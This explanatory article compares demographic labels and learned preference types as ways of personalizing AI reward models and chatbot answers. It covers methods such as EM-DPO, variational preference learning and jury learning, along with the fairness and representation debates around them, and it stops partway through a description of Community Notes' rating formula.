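# Demographic Labels or Learned Preference Types as the Basis for Conditioning AI Behavior

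## What it means to condition a model on a label or on a learned type

An AI system that answers different people differently needs some description of each person. Conditioning the system on that description means that its output, or the score a training program gives the output, depends on the description as well as on the request. The description can be a demographic label or a learned preference type. A demographic label is a named social category recorded for a person, such as an age band, gender, race, religion or country. A preference type is a grouping that an algorithm finds in people's ratings and choices without using demographic labels.

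Suppose a 67-year-old woman in Leeds asks a chatbot how an index fund works. A system that treats everyone alike sends her the kind of answer its raters liked best on average, perhaps four paragraphs with a short example. A system that has her age band on file might send something longer, if raters over 65 in its training data tended to pick fuller explanations. A third system has no record of her age, gender or country, but it has a record of three earlier occasions when she saw two answers side by side and picked the shorter one, so it sends her two sentences. The last two systems both tailor the answer to her, but they change its length in opposite directions.

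### Pairwise preferences and the reward model

Developers commonly tune chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see a prompt and two answers and pick the one they prefer. The developers use many of these comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that assigns a score r(x, y) to answer y given prompt x. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

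The link between numbers and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If two answers have equal rewards, the rater is equally likely to pick either one. If the rewards differ by 1.39, the rater picks the better answer 80% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the rewards. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, point out that rewards of 100 and 50 fit a choice as well as rewards of 50 and 0. This causes difficulty when different kinds of people have different reward functions, because the comparisons don't put those functions on a common scale.

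Fitting one reward function r(x, y) to everybody's choices assumes that everybody shares it. Suppose half the raters choose a concise answer over a detailed one 80% of the time and the other half do so 30% of the time. Pooled, the concise answer wins 55% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.20. The reward model therefore scores the two answers almost equally, although both groups have a clear preference. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that a pooled reward model reproduces the share of votes on each pair, and that the smaller group is always further from that share than the larger one. If the group that prefers concise answers makes up 80% of raters, the pooled figure is 70%, which is 10 points off for the majority and 40 points off for the minority. Li and colleagues add that a single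 reward may be reasonable where people mostly agree, such as on factual accuracy or safety.

Both remedies add a third argument to the reward:

- r(x, y, g), where g is a recorded label
- r(x, y, z), where z is a type inferred from the person's own ratings

The Bradley-Terry formula is unchanged in both cases, and the two approaches differ mainly in where the extra argument comes from. The label g comes from outside the preference data, from a sign-up form or a survey, and is available before the person has rated anything. A system can infer z only after the person has made some choices. The label also has a name, whereas z is an index or a list of numbers that somebody has to interpret. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, caution that a component that predicts comparisons well need not match any stable value, community or social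 group.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) describes a reward model that takes labels for sensitive attributes such as gender, race and marital status as input, to make it perform about equally well for each group. The labels come either from annotations or from classifiers that guess them, so they are not always supplied by the person they describe. For teaching, the paper treats instruction suited to a pupil's age as reasonable but advice that depends on gender as unreasonable, a distinction that recurs throughout the subject.

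More often, the label goes into the prompt. For one of the systems tested in *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a participant's age, gender and employment status in the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the conversation starts. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) gives language models that act as judges a profile, such as a gender and a race, and compares their ratings with those of real annotators from that group. Neither procedure needs a reward model fitted to the group's choices, so the label's effect depends on associations the language model learned in earlier training. Those associations are a much weaker guarantee that the output reflects the group's preferences than r(x, y, g) fitted to the group's own data.

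The word "demographic" covers many kinds of traits. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) has a table of "demographic groups", drawn from a benchmark for social bias, that includes age and race but also physical appearance, with the entries "pregnant", "short" and "obese". It lists "Jewish" under both race and religion. Opinion researchers often count political affiliation as demographic too. People largely choose a party for what they already believe, so party is closer to a value than to a birth year, and a system that conditions on it comes close to conditioning on opinions. Any finding that "demographics" predict preferences therefore depends on what the researchers counted as demographic.

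### How a system learns types

The simplest way to learn types is to assume there are K of them and sort people into them. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) does this with a method called EM-DPO. Developers need to know each rater's type to train one model per type, but they need those models to infer the types, by checking which model best predicts each rater's choices. Expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure from the 1970s, gets around this by starting with a guess, then alternating between estimating the raters' types and updating the models.

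1. For each rater, take each type's current share of the population and multiply it by the probability that this type's model gives to every choice the rater made. Rescale the results to sum to one. They are the rater's probabilities of belonging to each type.
2. Reset each type's share to the average of those probabilities across raters. Then retrain each type's model on all the comparisons, counting every comparison in proportion to the probability that its rater belongs to the type.

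The procedure repeats these steps for a set number of rounds. Each person is assigned a probability of belonging to each type rather than a single type, although the probabilities often end up close to zero or one. The retraining uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reward is implicit in how much more probable the tuned model makes an answer than the original model did.

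The first step is Bayes' rule, and the woman in Leeds will do as an example. Say there are two types, equally common. Type A picks the concise answer with probability 0.8 and type B with probability 0.3. She has picked it three times, so

P(A | three concise choices) = (0.5 × 0.8³) / (0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.3³) = 0.256 / 0.2695 ≈ 0.95

The probability that she is type A would have risen from 0.50 to 0.73 after one choice and to 0.88 after two. Before she made any choices, the system would have predicted a 55% chance that she would prefer the concise answer next time; now it predicts 77%. In the retraining step, her comparisons get a weight of 0.95 in the model for type A and 0.05 in the model for type B. If she next picks a detailed answer, the probability that she is type A falls to 0.84.

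The result also depends on how common the types are. If only one person in ten were type A, the same three choices would put the probability of type A at 0.68. The system therefore needs to observe more choices from people of a rare type before it can classify them confidently.

Some datasets have fewer than three choices per person, and Chidambaram and colleagues show that with a single two-way choice per rater, the types can be impossible to recover. Suppose half the raters have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. Every pair of answers then splits 50–50, just as it would if all the raters were indifferent, and adding more raters does not help. Asking each rater to pick a favorite from three answers does help. Suppose the answers sit at −1, 0 and +1 on the disputed quality, and the two groups weight that quality by +1 and −1. Each extreme answer then gets about 38% of the picks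 and the middle one gets 24%, while indifferent raters would give a third to each. The general proof, which they take from econometrics, assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the answers vary enough. Many varied two-way choices from the same person also solve the problem, but the number required grows with the complexity of the reward model.

They tested this on synthetic raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each rater made a single choice. Accuracy for the opposed pair rose from 0.52 and 0.55 with two options to 0.58 for both with three, while accuracy for the third personality fell from 0.65 to 0.63. The gain was small, at least in this setup. They also concede that real preferences most likely lie on a continuum, so any fixed set of types is an approximation.

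Variational Preference Learning, the method of Poddar and colleagues, represents a person's preferences as a vector z rather than as one of a fixed number of types. A network called an encoder takes a handful of one person's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over z, which is a best guess with a margin of uncertainty. A second network, the decoder, takes the prompt, the answer and a value of z drawn from that distribution, and returns the reward. Training adjusts both networks together so that the reward predicts the person's choices, and it penalizes the encoder when a person's distribution is far from a common starting distribution. Beyond ordinary RLHF data, the only information the method uses is which comparisons came from the same rater.

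A new user can then answer a few questions (two to eight in the language-model version), and the encoder estimates her z without retraining. Because the encoder also outputs a measure of its uncertainty, the system can choose the questions that would reduce it most. In simulated robot tasks, this halved the number of questions needed for the same performance. When Poddar and colleagues plotted z for simulated users who cared about either helpfulness or honesty, the users formed two clusters, so types can appear even when nobody has specified how many to look for.

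Learned types can also fail to appear. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that with sparse data and a powerful decoder, the method often makes no use of z, because the decoder already receives the full text of the prompt and answer and can fit the choices tolerably well from those alone. To test for this, they reverse all of a user's choices to create an imaginary opposite user, then run both users through the encoder. If the two come out the same, z contains nothing about the user, and the system has gone back to a single reward for everyone. This happened on a simple dataset about pets with one language model of eight billion parameters but not with a smaller one. To prevent it, Kim and Kim train the encoder so that reversed choices give a mirrored z.

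The P-DPO method of Li and colleagues comes at the problem from the user's side. Each known user i has a user embedding, a learned vector that stands for that person's preferences, and in the version of interest here it is a weighted mix of K vectors that all users share:

eᵢ = V · wᵢ

V holds the K shared vectors, and wᵢ holds the weights for user i. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the user belongs to a single type, much as in EM-DPO. Otherwise the user's embedding is a blend, say 0.7 of one vector and 0.3 of another. Training fits V, the weights and the language model together, and the embedding goes in front of the prompt as if it were a few extra words. Users who are not in the training data get a generic embedding, learned from the same comparisons with the raters' identities removed.

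A small experiment by Li and colleagues shows what such an embedding captures. They took data from ten annotators of Reddit summaries and relabeled it so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. After training, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. The training data contained no empty summaries, but the inference is correct, because someone who always prefers the shorter text would like an empty one best. The model had learned the preference revealed by the choices, but no common sense about what the annotators might have wanted from a summary.

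Other methods have the same structure. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) starts from a population of human types, each with its own Bradley-Terry reward, and uses one model to infer a new person's reward from a few comparisons placed in its input. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each user's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal deviation. This let them test what the deviation adds, and they found that it added nothing reliable on two real datasets.

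A system can use both labels and types. P-DPO can take a text description of the user, including demographics, alongside the learned embedding. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, recommends both latent user types and contrasts between demographic groups as ways of finding structure in disagreement. Even a system with no description of the user may adapt to some extent. EM-DPO assumes that raters receive their prompts at random, but real users write their own. Kirk and colleagues note that people who ask similar things may also like similar answers, so a model trained on everyone's pooled choices can pick up part of the pattern from the prompt. This may help explain why P-DPO only narrowly beat pooled training in their experiment with 530 people, though it clearly beat prompting.

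### Representing a population and addressing a person

People who argue about conditioning often conflate two uses of a description. Developers can use it to represent a population when they build or evaluate a system for many people, by deciding whose ratings count in training and how much. They can also use it to determine how the system answers its current user.

A model's annotators and its users are usually different people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the annotators whose judgments become the "human preferences" in training from the end users who later talk to the model. It adds that project managers and clients often decide which values the annotators should apply. A description of the annotators can therefore shape a system that has no information about its users.

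Labels and types can each be used to decide whom a system represents or to tailor it to a particular user. The PRISM dataset, from which Kirk and colleagues re-recruited their participants, includes samples of 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. This represents people by label without requiring a chatbot to have any user's ethnicity. Writing a user's age and gender into the system prompt tailors the system to her by label. EM-DPO produces a separate model for each type, and giving a user the model that fits her choices tailors the system to her by type. Chidambaram and colleagues also combine those models into one for cases where the user's type is unknown. They measure each type's loss by how much worse it fares under the combined model than under its own, and train the combined model to keep the largest loss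 small. Everyone then uses the same system, and the types only determine whose dissatisfaction counted in building it.

Success at one use is poor evidence of success at the other. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages correctly predicts that 50% of the whole population chooses A, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Conversely, a system may predict each of its current users very well but provide no information about the views of people who don't use it. The two uses also raise different objections. Someone can want ethnic quotas in a panel of raters and be appalled at a chatbot that changes its answers according to the user's ethnicity.

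The dispute is over which description to condition on. Critics of demographic labels object that conditioning on them judges people by beliefs about their group (stereotyping), treats the group as if it had a fixed inner nature (essentialism), and uses protected attributes, the characteristics on which law restricts differential treatment. Critics of learned types reply that a type can carry information about those same attributes without anyone noticing, and that people can hardly check or challenge an unnamed category that nobody told them about. Some of the disagreement is empirical, about which description predicts better and for whom, and about how much can be inferred about a person's race or gender from a learned type. The rest is about what people are owed when a system sorts them, which better predictions would not settle.

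## The case for demographic labels

People who defend demographic labels argue mostly from what members of a group have lived through and from what a developer can count and publish. Prediction is only part of their case, and they rarely claim that a person's age or race reveals which answers she prefers.

### Representation

Political theorists developed the central argument in the 1990s, in a debate about who should sit in legislatures. Iris Marion Young, in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), distinguished social groups from aggregates. An aggregate is any set of people who share an attribute, such as eye color or the make of their car. Members of a social group share a history, other people identify them as members, and most of them did not choose to belong. Young later added that they share a perspective, meaning that they start from the same experiences and questions, though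 they may reach opposite conclusions. A learned preference type is an aggregate by her definition. People who pick the shorter of two answers share a habit, but others don't identify them as a group or refuse them jobs because of it.

Anne Phillips argued in *The Politics of Presence* (1995) that it isn't enough for a legislature to contain the right mix of opinions, whoever voices them. One of her reasons is that parties fix their programs in advance, so individual legislators decide the questions that nobody foresaw. She conceded that electing more women doesn't guarantee any particular policy. In a 1999 article, "Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?", Jane Mansbridge answered with a contingent yes. Descriptive representation means that representatives share the visible traits or the experiences of the people they represent. Mansbridge thought it worth its drawbacks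 when a group has reason to distrust outsiders, when its interests on an issue are still unformed, when others have long treated its members as unfit to govern, or when past exclusion has damaged an institution's legitimacy.

A developer who pools everyone's ratings lets the majority of raters decide, and without labels nobody can tell who that majority was. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, made the choice explicit for a classifier that detects toxic comments. It works as follows:

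1. The developer fills twelve seats on a jury by describing who should sit in each. A description can be as broad as "a woman" or as narrow as "a Black LGBTQ+ woman".
2. The system draws annotators who fit the descriptions, at random, from the people who rated the training data.
3. A model predicts how each of the twelve would score the new comment, from 0 (not toxic) to 4, and the system averages the predictions.
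4. The system repeats the draw many times and returns the verdict of the median jury, together with the share of juries that would have decided otherwise.

The training data for jury learning held 107,620 comments with five ratings each, from 17,280 annotators who had stated their gender, race, age, politics and other characteristics. They disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was toxic at all, so any classifier's output will contradict some annotators' judgments. The labels determine who is on the jury, and the model predicts each juror's vote by combining a learned vector for that annotator with vectors for the annotator's groups and the text of the comment. Gordon and colleagues modeled individuals so that no group would appear to hold a single opinion. Jury learning is therefore partly a user-embedding method that also uses demographic labels.

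Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. The juries had 2.9 times the representation of non-White people in the original dataset and 31.5 times that of non-binary people, and they changed 14% of the classifications. On average, the model's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on pooled ratings. The system can also find the smallest change in a jury's composition that would reverse its verdict, so a critic can see how much the verdict depended on who was on the jury.

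A developer who states a jury's composition openly can still choose it badly. Gordon and colleagues claim progress only "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor", and the same interface would accept a jury of twelve men. They argue in defense that every classifier already has a jury, which majority voting conceals. That seems right to me, but disclosure has limits. Users can object to "six men and six women" once they read it, but they still need someone who is obliged to consider the objection.

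A harder problem is that the theorists had in mind legislators, who can speak, amend a bill or raise a subject that nobody else thought of. A rater only chooses among answers that somebody else wrote, and a simulated juror does not even do that. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this restricts what raters can express. The study sampled sets of four answers to everyday prompts from 21 language models and checked whether each set included at least one answer that leaned toward traditional values, such as religious belief, or toward "survival" values, such as economic security. On average, 15% of the sets had a traditional answer and 30% had a survival one, so raters who would have preferred such an answer usually had no way to show it. Even on PRISM, whose raters were recruited with demographic balance in mind, standard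 training methods learned these preferences poorly.

Zhang and colleagues largely fixed the lack of variety in the answers people were offered by asking one model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. They then used this technique to collect 233,319 comparisons in five countries, from samples balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. On this account, balancing a panel by demographic label still matters, but the panelists have little to choose between if the developer neglects the range of answers.

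### Questions with different right answers

Another argument for demographic labels is accuracy. United States draft law applies to men and not to women, so a model that describes the same obligation for both is wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fairness research has largely missed such cases. A model that ignored group differences could pass 32 of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed.

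They wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The groups differ in a way that matters in only half of the questions. Four of the benchmarks are descriptive, with answers that rest on fact or law. One descriptive question asks whether a clothing store that forbids employees to wear anything on their heads may refuse a baseball cap or a hijab. The store may refuse the cap, but American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice. The other four are normative and ask, for example, which of two insulting assumptions does more harm, or who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

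Two scores summarize a model's answers:

Difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

Contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

Here A, B and C count the questions on which the groups differ. The model picks the right group in A, picks the wrong one in B, and answers that there is no difference in C. D and E count the questions on which the groups don't differ but the model picks one of them anyway. Guessing scores one third on both difference awareness and contextual awareness. A model that always picked a group, and picked the right one whenever the groups differed, would score 1 on difference awareness and 0.5 on contextual awareness.

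Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024, all of which developers have since replaced. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored as almost perfectly fair on two popular older benchmarks, at 0.95 or above, but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Prompts that tell a model to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, including on factual questions. A model that had correctly reported that women were overrepresented in an occupation would deny it after such a prompt. Prompts that encouraged attention to differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

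People can dispute the benchmarks' answers where those depend on values. An opponent of affirmative action, for example, will reject the benchmark that treats a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts as the right answer. Wang and colleagues accept this, advise against averaging the eight scores and invite users to leave out benchmarks whose values they don't share. The descriptive half of the benchmarks is much harder to dismiss.

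A more serious problem with using difference awareness to defend conditioning is that the questions it concerns name the groups they are about. A model can know what the law says about hijabs without knowing the asker's religion. Wang and colleagues themselves separate difference awareness from personalization by social identity. The two overlap only when the question is about the asker. If a user asks, "Does the draft apply to me?", the answer depends on the user's sex, and a system that doesn't know it must ask or cover both cases. So the argument justifies using a label for a question whose answer depends on it, but not keeping the label in the system prompt for every other question.

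### How differently groups rate

If groups judged answers alike, it would matter little in practice whose feedback a developer used. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups differ, using 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender. The answers came from a model without safety filters, which the researchers sometimes told to adopt a persona, such as an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy.

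Their summary states that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. This figure is easy to misread because it comes from an odds ratio. The odds that a man gave a higher toxicity rating were 0.82 times the odds for a comparable woman. The table converts each significant effect into a more familiar form, the share of the other group that would agree that an answer has the quality if half of the reference group did.

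| Group and reference group | Quality | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, if 50% of the reference group does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black, compared with White | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
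| Black, compared with White | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
| Aged 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |

These are seven of the 70 group effects that Ali and colleagues estimated. Chance alone would make three or four of 70 look significant at the usual 5% level, but six of the seven also pass a stricter 1% test, so most are probably real. The one that fails the stricter test is the difference between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness. Country had no significant effect on any of the five qualities. Two of the seven effects concern political orientation, which is demographic only in the loose sense.

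Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and at most 0.44 in any group. Zhang and colleagues found a similar spread within each of their five countries, where people's preferences ranged from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression.

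Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models on each group's feedback separately, using the same number of ratings for each group. Training on women's feedback produced answers about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than training on men's. Answers scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness after training on liberals' feedback than on conservatives', and higher by a similar amount after training on White raters' feedback than on Black raters'. The effects on one quality did not extend to the other.

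Whose feedback a developer uses therefore affects the model. It is less clear whether the effect is good or bad, because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did. If a model trained on Black participants' feedback then scores lower on emotional awareness, the reason may be that GPT-4o-mini's scoring uses a different standard from theirs. Two experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 85% of a sample of 50 answers, but that doesn't establish which standard is right.

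The same experiments also weaken the case for labels in one respect. Keeping every rater's rating cut toxicity by about 8 points more than reducing the ratings to a majority vote, which is more than twice the difference between women's and men's feedback. Using a five-point scale instead of a two-point one also made a slightly larger difference than gender. A developer can make both changes without recording anything about who the raters are. Defenders of labels can fairly answer that a small average difference in toxicity ratings may be concentrated on the comments that hurt one group most, which these averages don't test.

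### People who have not rated anything

A demographic label doesn't depend on a rating history, so it can describe people who have never used a chatbot. This matters most for representation, because a developer can compare raters' age, education and religion with a census to see whether the raters were typical. A census doesn't record the preference types that EM-DPO learns. If EM-DPO estimates that 30% of raters belong to a type, the developer can't check whether the same share holds in the wider population.

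*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from researchers at Amazon, estimates how a country's people would answer a survey question without any survey responses to learn from. A language model first decides which of education, religion and ethnicity are relevant to the question; the method always includes age and gender. The system then combines the categories into groups and estimates each group's size by multiplying published population shares, as if the traits were independent. For a question put to Belgians about Germany's influence in the European Union, for example, the largest group is Christian men aged 15 to 64 with higher education, at about 11%. After discarding implausible combinations, the language model invents a typical member of each group and writes one to three views that such a person might hold. Each view yields a probability for every answer option,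 and the system averages these probabilities within each group and then across groups.

Wu and colleagues compared the estimates with real survey results from 131 countries. They measured error as Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they diverge. Across four language models and two sets of questions, the error was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that averages models trained on text from different communities.

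To find out what the groups contributed, they removed them and asked for varied views from the country as a whole. The error rose in seven of eight settings. With one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, on the larger set of questions, it went from 0.268 to 0.306, while Modular Pluralism stood at 0.355. Over half of the improvement in that setting thus came from asking for several views at all, and the rest from organizing them by group. (The reduced version still had one label, the country.)

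Another test kept the demographic groups but allowed each only one view. On the larger set of questions, this did worse than using no groups for all four models, with an error of 0.385 for Qwen2.5-7B. Labels helped when the system assumed that people with the same label disagree.

Weighting every group equally produced slightly lower errors overall than weighting groups by their census size, apparently because the estimates for larger groups were less accurate. Wu and colleagues caution that this doesn't make equal weighting a rule of fairness.

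None of this shows that a label helps a system answer a particular person. The method estimates populations rather than addressing individuals, and its ethics statement rules out using demographic attributes to target them. A system could give the woman in Leeds a longer first answer because of her age band, but having a label early helps little if it predicts individuals weakly, as much of the evidence suggests. A few questions about how she likes her answers would also make up for the lack of history. The argument still supports using labels to estimate what people outside the system think, since there is no rating history to wait for. Even there, Wu and colleagues warn that the language model may supply stereotypes instead of people's actual views, and that its plausibility filter may remove real minorities.

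### The essentialism objection

Critics of labels object that all these arguments encourage people to see a group as having a fixed inner nature. When a database field for race changes a model's output, race looks like a property of the person, as height is. This mistake is easy to make. Ali and colleagues conclude that demographic groups "differ fundamentally in how they evaluate harm", although their typical effect is the difference between 50% and 56%. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that treating groups differently in the wrong situation presents their differences as rigid and legitimate.

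Defenders reply that a label records how people are treated and makes no claim about what they are. A Black moderator may recognize a racist insult sooner than her colleagues because people have aimed such insults at her. Alex Hanna and colleagues develop this view of race in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019). Drawing on critical race theory and sociology, they reject treating race as a fixed attribute and focus on the social processes that produce racial inequality. They also stress that race has several dimensions. A woman may identify as one race while strangers classify her as another, so a researcher has to decide which one a study needs.

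The reply is a good one, but it considerably narrows the case for labels. If a label matters because it indicates how people are treated, it is relevant only where that treatment is, such as in moderating harassment or checking whether a model serves some groups worse. It isn't relevant to how long an explanation of index funds should be. To justify using labels there, the defender has to return to the argument that they predict what users prefer.

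The usual data may also measure the wrong thing, because raters state their own race on a form, whereas abuse depends on the race other people perceive. Categories also transfer poorly between countries. Ali and colleagues had to fit American and German participants into one set of ethnic groups, although the two countries have very different histories of racial classification. And if the label matters only as a sign of experience, a developer could ask raters directly whether strangers have harassed them online. Young and Phillips would presumably answer that a questionnaire captures only the experiences its author thought to ask about, which is why they wanted people present.

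Treatment also changes, so the justification can expire. Mansbridge accepted this, since her "yes" depended on histories of mistrust and exclusion that might one day end. A developer who relies on the same reasoning needs to say which history justifies each label, and to drop the label when that history no longer justifies it. This is feasible for a panel of raters, because someone chooses the seats deliberately and can revise them. It is much harder when a chatbot's prompt includes the user's race, because the model's associations determine what the label does and may produce a caricature, in which case the system is also treating the user as a member of her group.

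## The case for learned preference types

Defenders of learned preference types start from that complaint. If a system needs a description of the woman in Leeds, they would rather it use the three answers she picked than her birth year. They expect her answers to predict her preferences better, but several of their arguments would hold even if the two predicted equally well.

### Values people can choose

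One of these arguments is about fairness. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) represent each person by a value profile, a short text about their values. One language model writes the profile from some of the person's past ratings, and a second model uses it to predict the person's other ratings. They point out that people don't choose their country of birth or their economic opportunities. Values also depend partly on these circumstances, but people can adopt and revise their values. The researchers therefore suggest that it may be more justifiable to represent people by values they endorse on reflection than by groups they may not have chosen to join.

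One argument for learned preference types is "in the spirit of luck egalitarianism", the view that justice should remove disadvantages that come from bad luck but may leave people to bear the results of their own choices. On this view, a person has less reason to complain when a system treats her differently because of something she endorses. Someone who gets blunt answers because she values plain speaking has less to object to than someone who gets them because of where she was born, which is a matter of luck.

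Luck egalitarians disagree about whether people are responsible for their preferences. Ronald Dworkin, whose essays on equality appear in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), held people responsible for the tastes and ambitions they identify with, whether or not they chose them. G. A. Cohen objected in "On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice" (1989) that many people never chose their expensive tastes and may deserve help with the cost. Dworkin's view suits defenders of learned preference types better, since hardly anyone chooses to like short explanations. But it applies only to preferences people identify with, and a rating is weak evidence that they do.

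The woman in Leeds may have picked three concise answers because she was reading on her phone, but EM-DPO would still assign a 95% probability to her being type A. People also make choices they would disown. A user who keeps picking the more flattering of two answers might be embarrassed to find "likes flattery" in her profile. Sorensen and colleagues concede that value profiles are guesses. Several sets of values could explain the same ratings, and the model may settle on one of them arbitrarily.

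They reply that a person can read a profile in plain language and correct it. They compare this to John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people draw general principles from their judgments about particular cases and then revise both until they fit together. Here the ratings are the judgments and the profile contains the principles. The reply works only for a written profile that its subject has seen. EM-DPO and Variational Preference Learning produce an index or a list of numbers that nobody shows her, so the user who chose three answers can't correct her assignment to type A, which she didn't choose.

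The same reasoning also gives developers a reason to record demographic labels, because an egalitarian who wants to correct unchosen disadvantages has to know who suffers them. Sorensen and colleagues accept this and say that demographic data can still be important for measuring disparities between groups. Their argument is about how a system should address a person, so developers who accept it can still check the results by race or gender.

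### Categories that stay provisional

Other defenders distrust social categories, and they can draw on a long debate among scholars of gender and race. In *The Complexity of Intersectionality*, McCall (2005) sorted research on how gender, race and class combine by its attitude to categories. Anticategorical researchers try to dismantle categories because they think social life is too complex and fluid for fixed ones, and that drawing them helps produce inequality between groups. Intracategorical researchers focus on particular groups that the usual categories overlook, such as Black women. Intercategorical researchers provisionally adopt the existing categories to measure inequality between groups.

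A developer who declines to record race or gender and lets groupings emerge from the data is following something that only loosely resembles the anticategorical approach, because the data still sorts people into K types. A consistent anticategorical critic would object to "type A" as well as to "woman". User embeddings are a closer match, since they give each person a position without drawing boundaries between groups. McCall herself argued for the intercategorical approach.

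Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial Categories in Machine Learning*, apply a similar distrust to algorithms. They describe a dilemma for designers. A system that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality, because its data come from an unequal society. A system that uses racial categories to correct the inequality treats them as facts about people, although they began as a way of ranking people. Benthall and Haynes propose to detect the groups that segregation has produced, without naming any race:

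1. Collect data on what leads people to classify one another by race, such as physical appearance (perhaps from photographs), social class and national origin.
2. Add up the data for everyone who lives in the same neighborhood, and normalize the totals so that large and small neighborhoods are comparable.
3. Find the combination of traits that varies most between neighborhoods. Statisticians call this the first principal component.
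4. Score each person on that combination and divide the population at a threshold. The resulting groups take the place of racial groups in whatever fairness correction the system applies.

In a city whose neighborhoods differ mainly in skin color and income, the division will follow those two traits. Elsewhere it may follow national origin, and it will change as a city's population changes. Another version of the method uses pairs of people connected in a social network instead of neighborhoods.

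Benthall and Haynes did not build or test the system. They note that the groups might not match any recognizable racial category, and critics could then say that the system fails to address racial inequality. But they would count discovering an unrecognized line of segregation as a benefit. The proposal supports preference types only by analogy. Its inputs are appearance, class and ancestry rather than ratings, and its purpose is to treat the groups alike, whereas a developer learns preference types to treat people differently.

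Hanna and colleagues, in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, agree with the diagnosis but think replacing racial categories with inferred ones would be a "grave error". Race still has power over people's lives, they argue, so a measurement that leaves it out avoids the problem. Groups derived from housing patterns may also make little sense in a study of courts or schools. And people will read the new groups as races, as customers of genetic testing companies do with their ancestry results, despite geneticists' warnings.

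Defenders of preference types can answer that these types don't have to replace race. A type that records a preference for short answers isn't meant to explain inequality, and a developer who uses it can keep racial labels for audits. This is a sound answer to the first two points, but the third still applies to any type that correlates with race. How often that happens is an empirical question.

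### Groups that form from votes

Another argument is that a group has a stronger claim to be taken into account when it is based on what people have done. Polis, an online consultation platform that Taiwan used when deciding how to regulate Uber, forms groups this way. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's, without having to state their age or political party. The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, reduces the columns to a few dimensions, and clusters people who voted alike into opinion groups.

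Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, contrast two assumptions about what makes a result representative. Pollsters rely on the microcosm hypothesis, that a small sample can stand for a population it resembles. Polis and similar systems rely on the bridging hypothesis, that a statement is representative if people who otherwise have little in common endorse it.

X, formerly Twitter, uses the bridging hypothesis to decide what to publish in Community Notes, its system for attaching corrections to misleading posts. Users write the notes and other users rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the formula for the rating that user u is likely to give note n:

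predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is a constant, the same for every rating.
- iᵤ is the user term, which is higher for generous raters.
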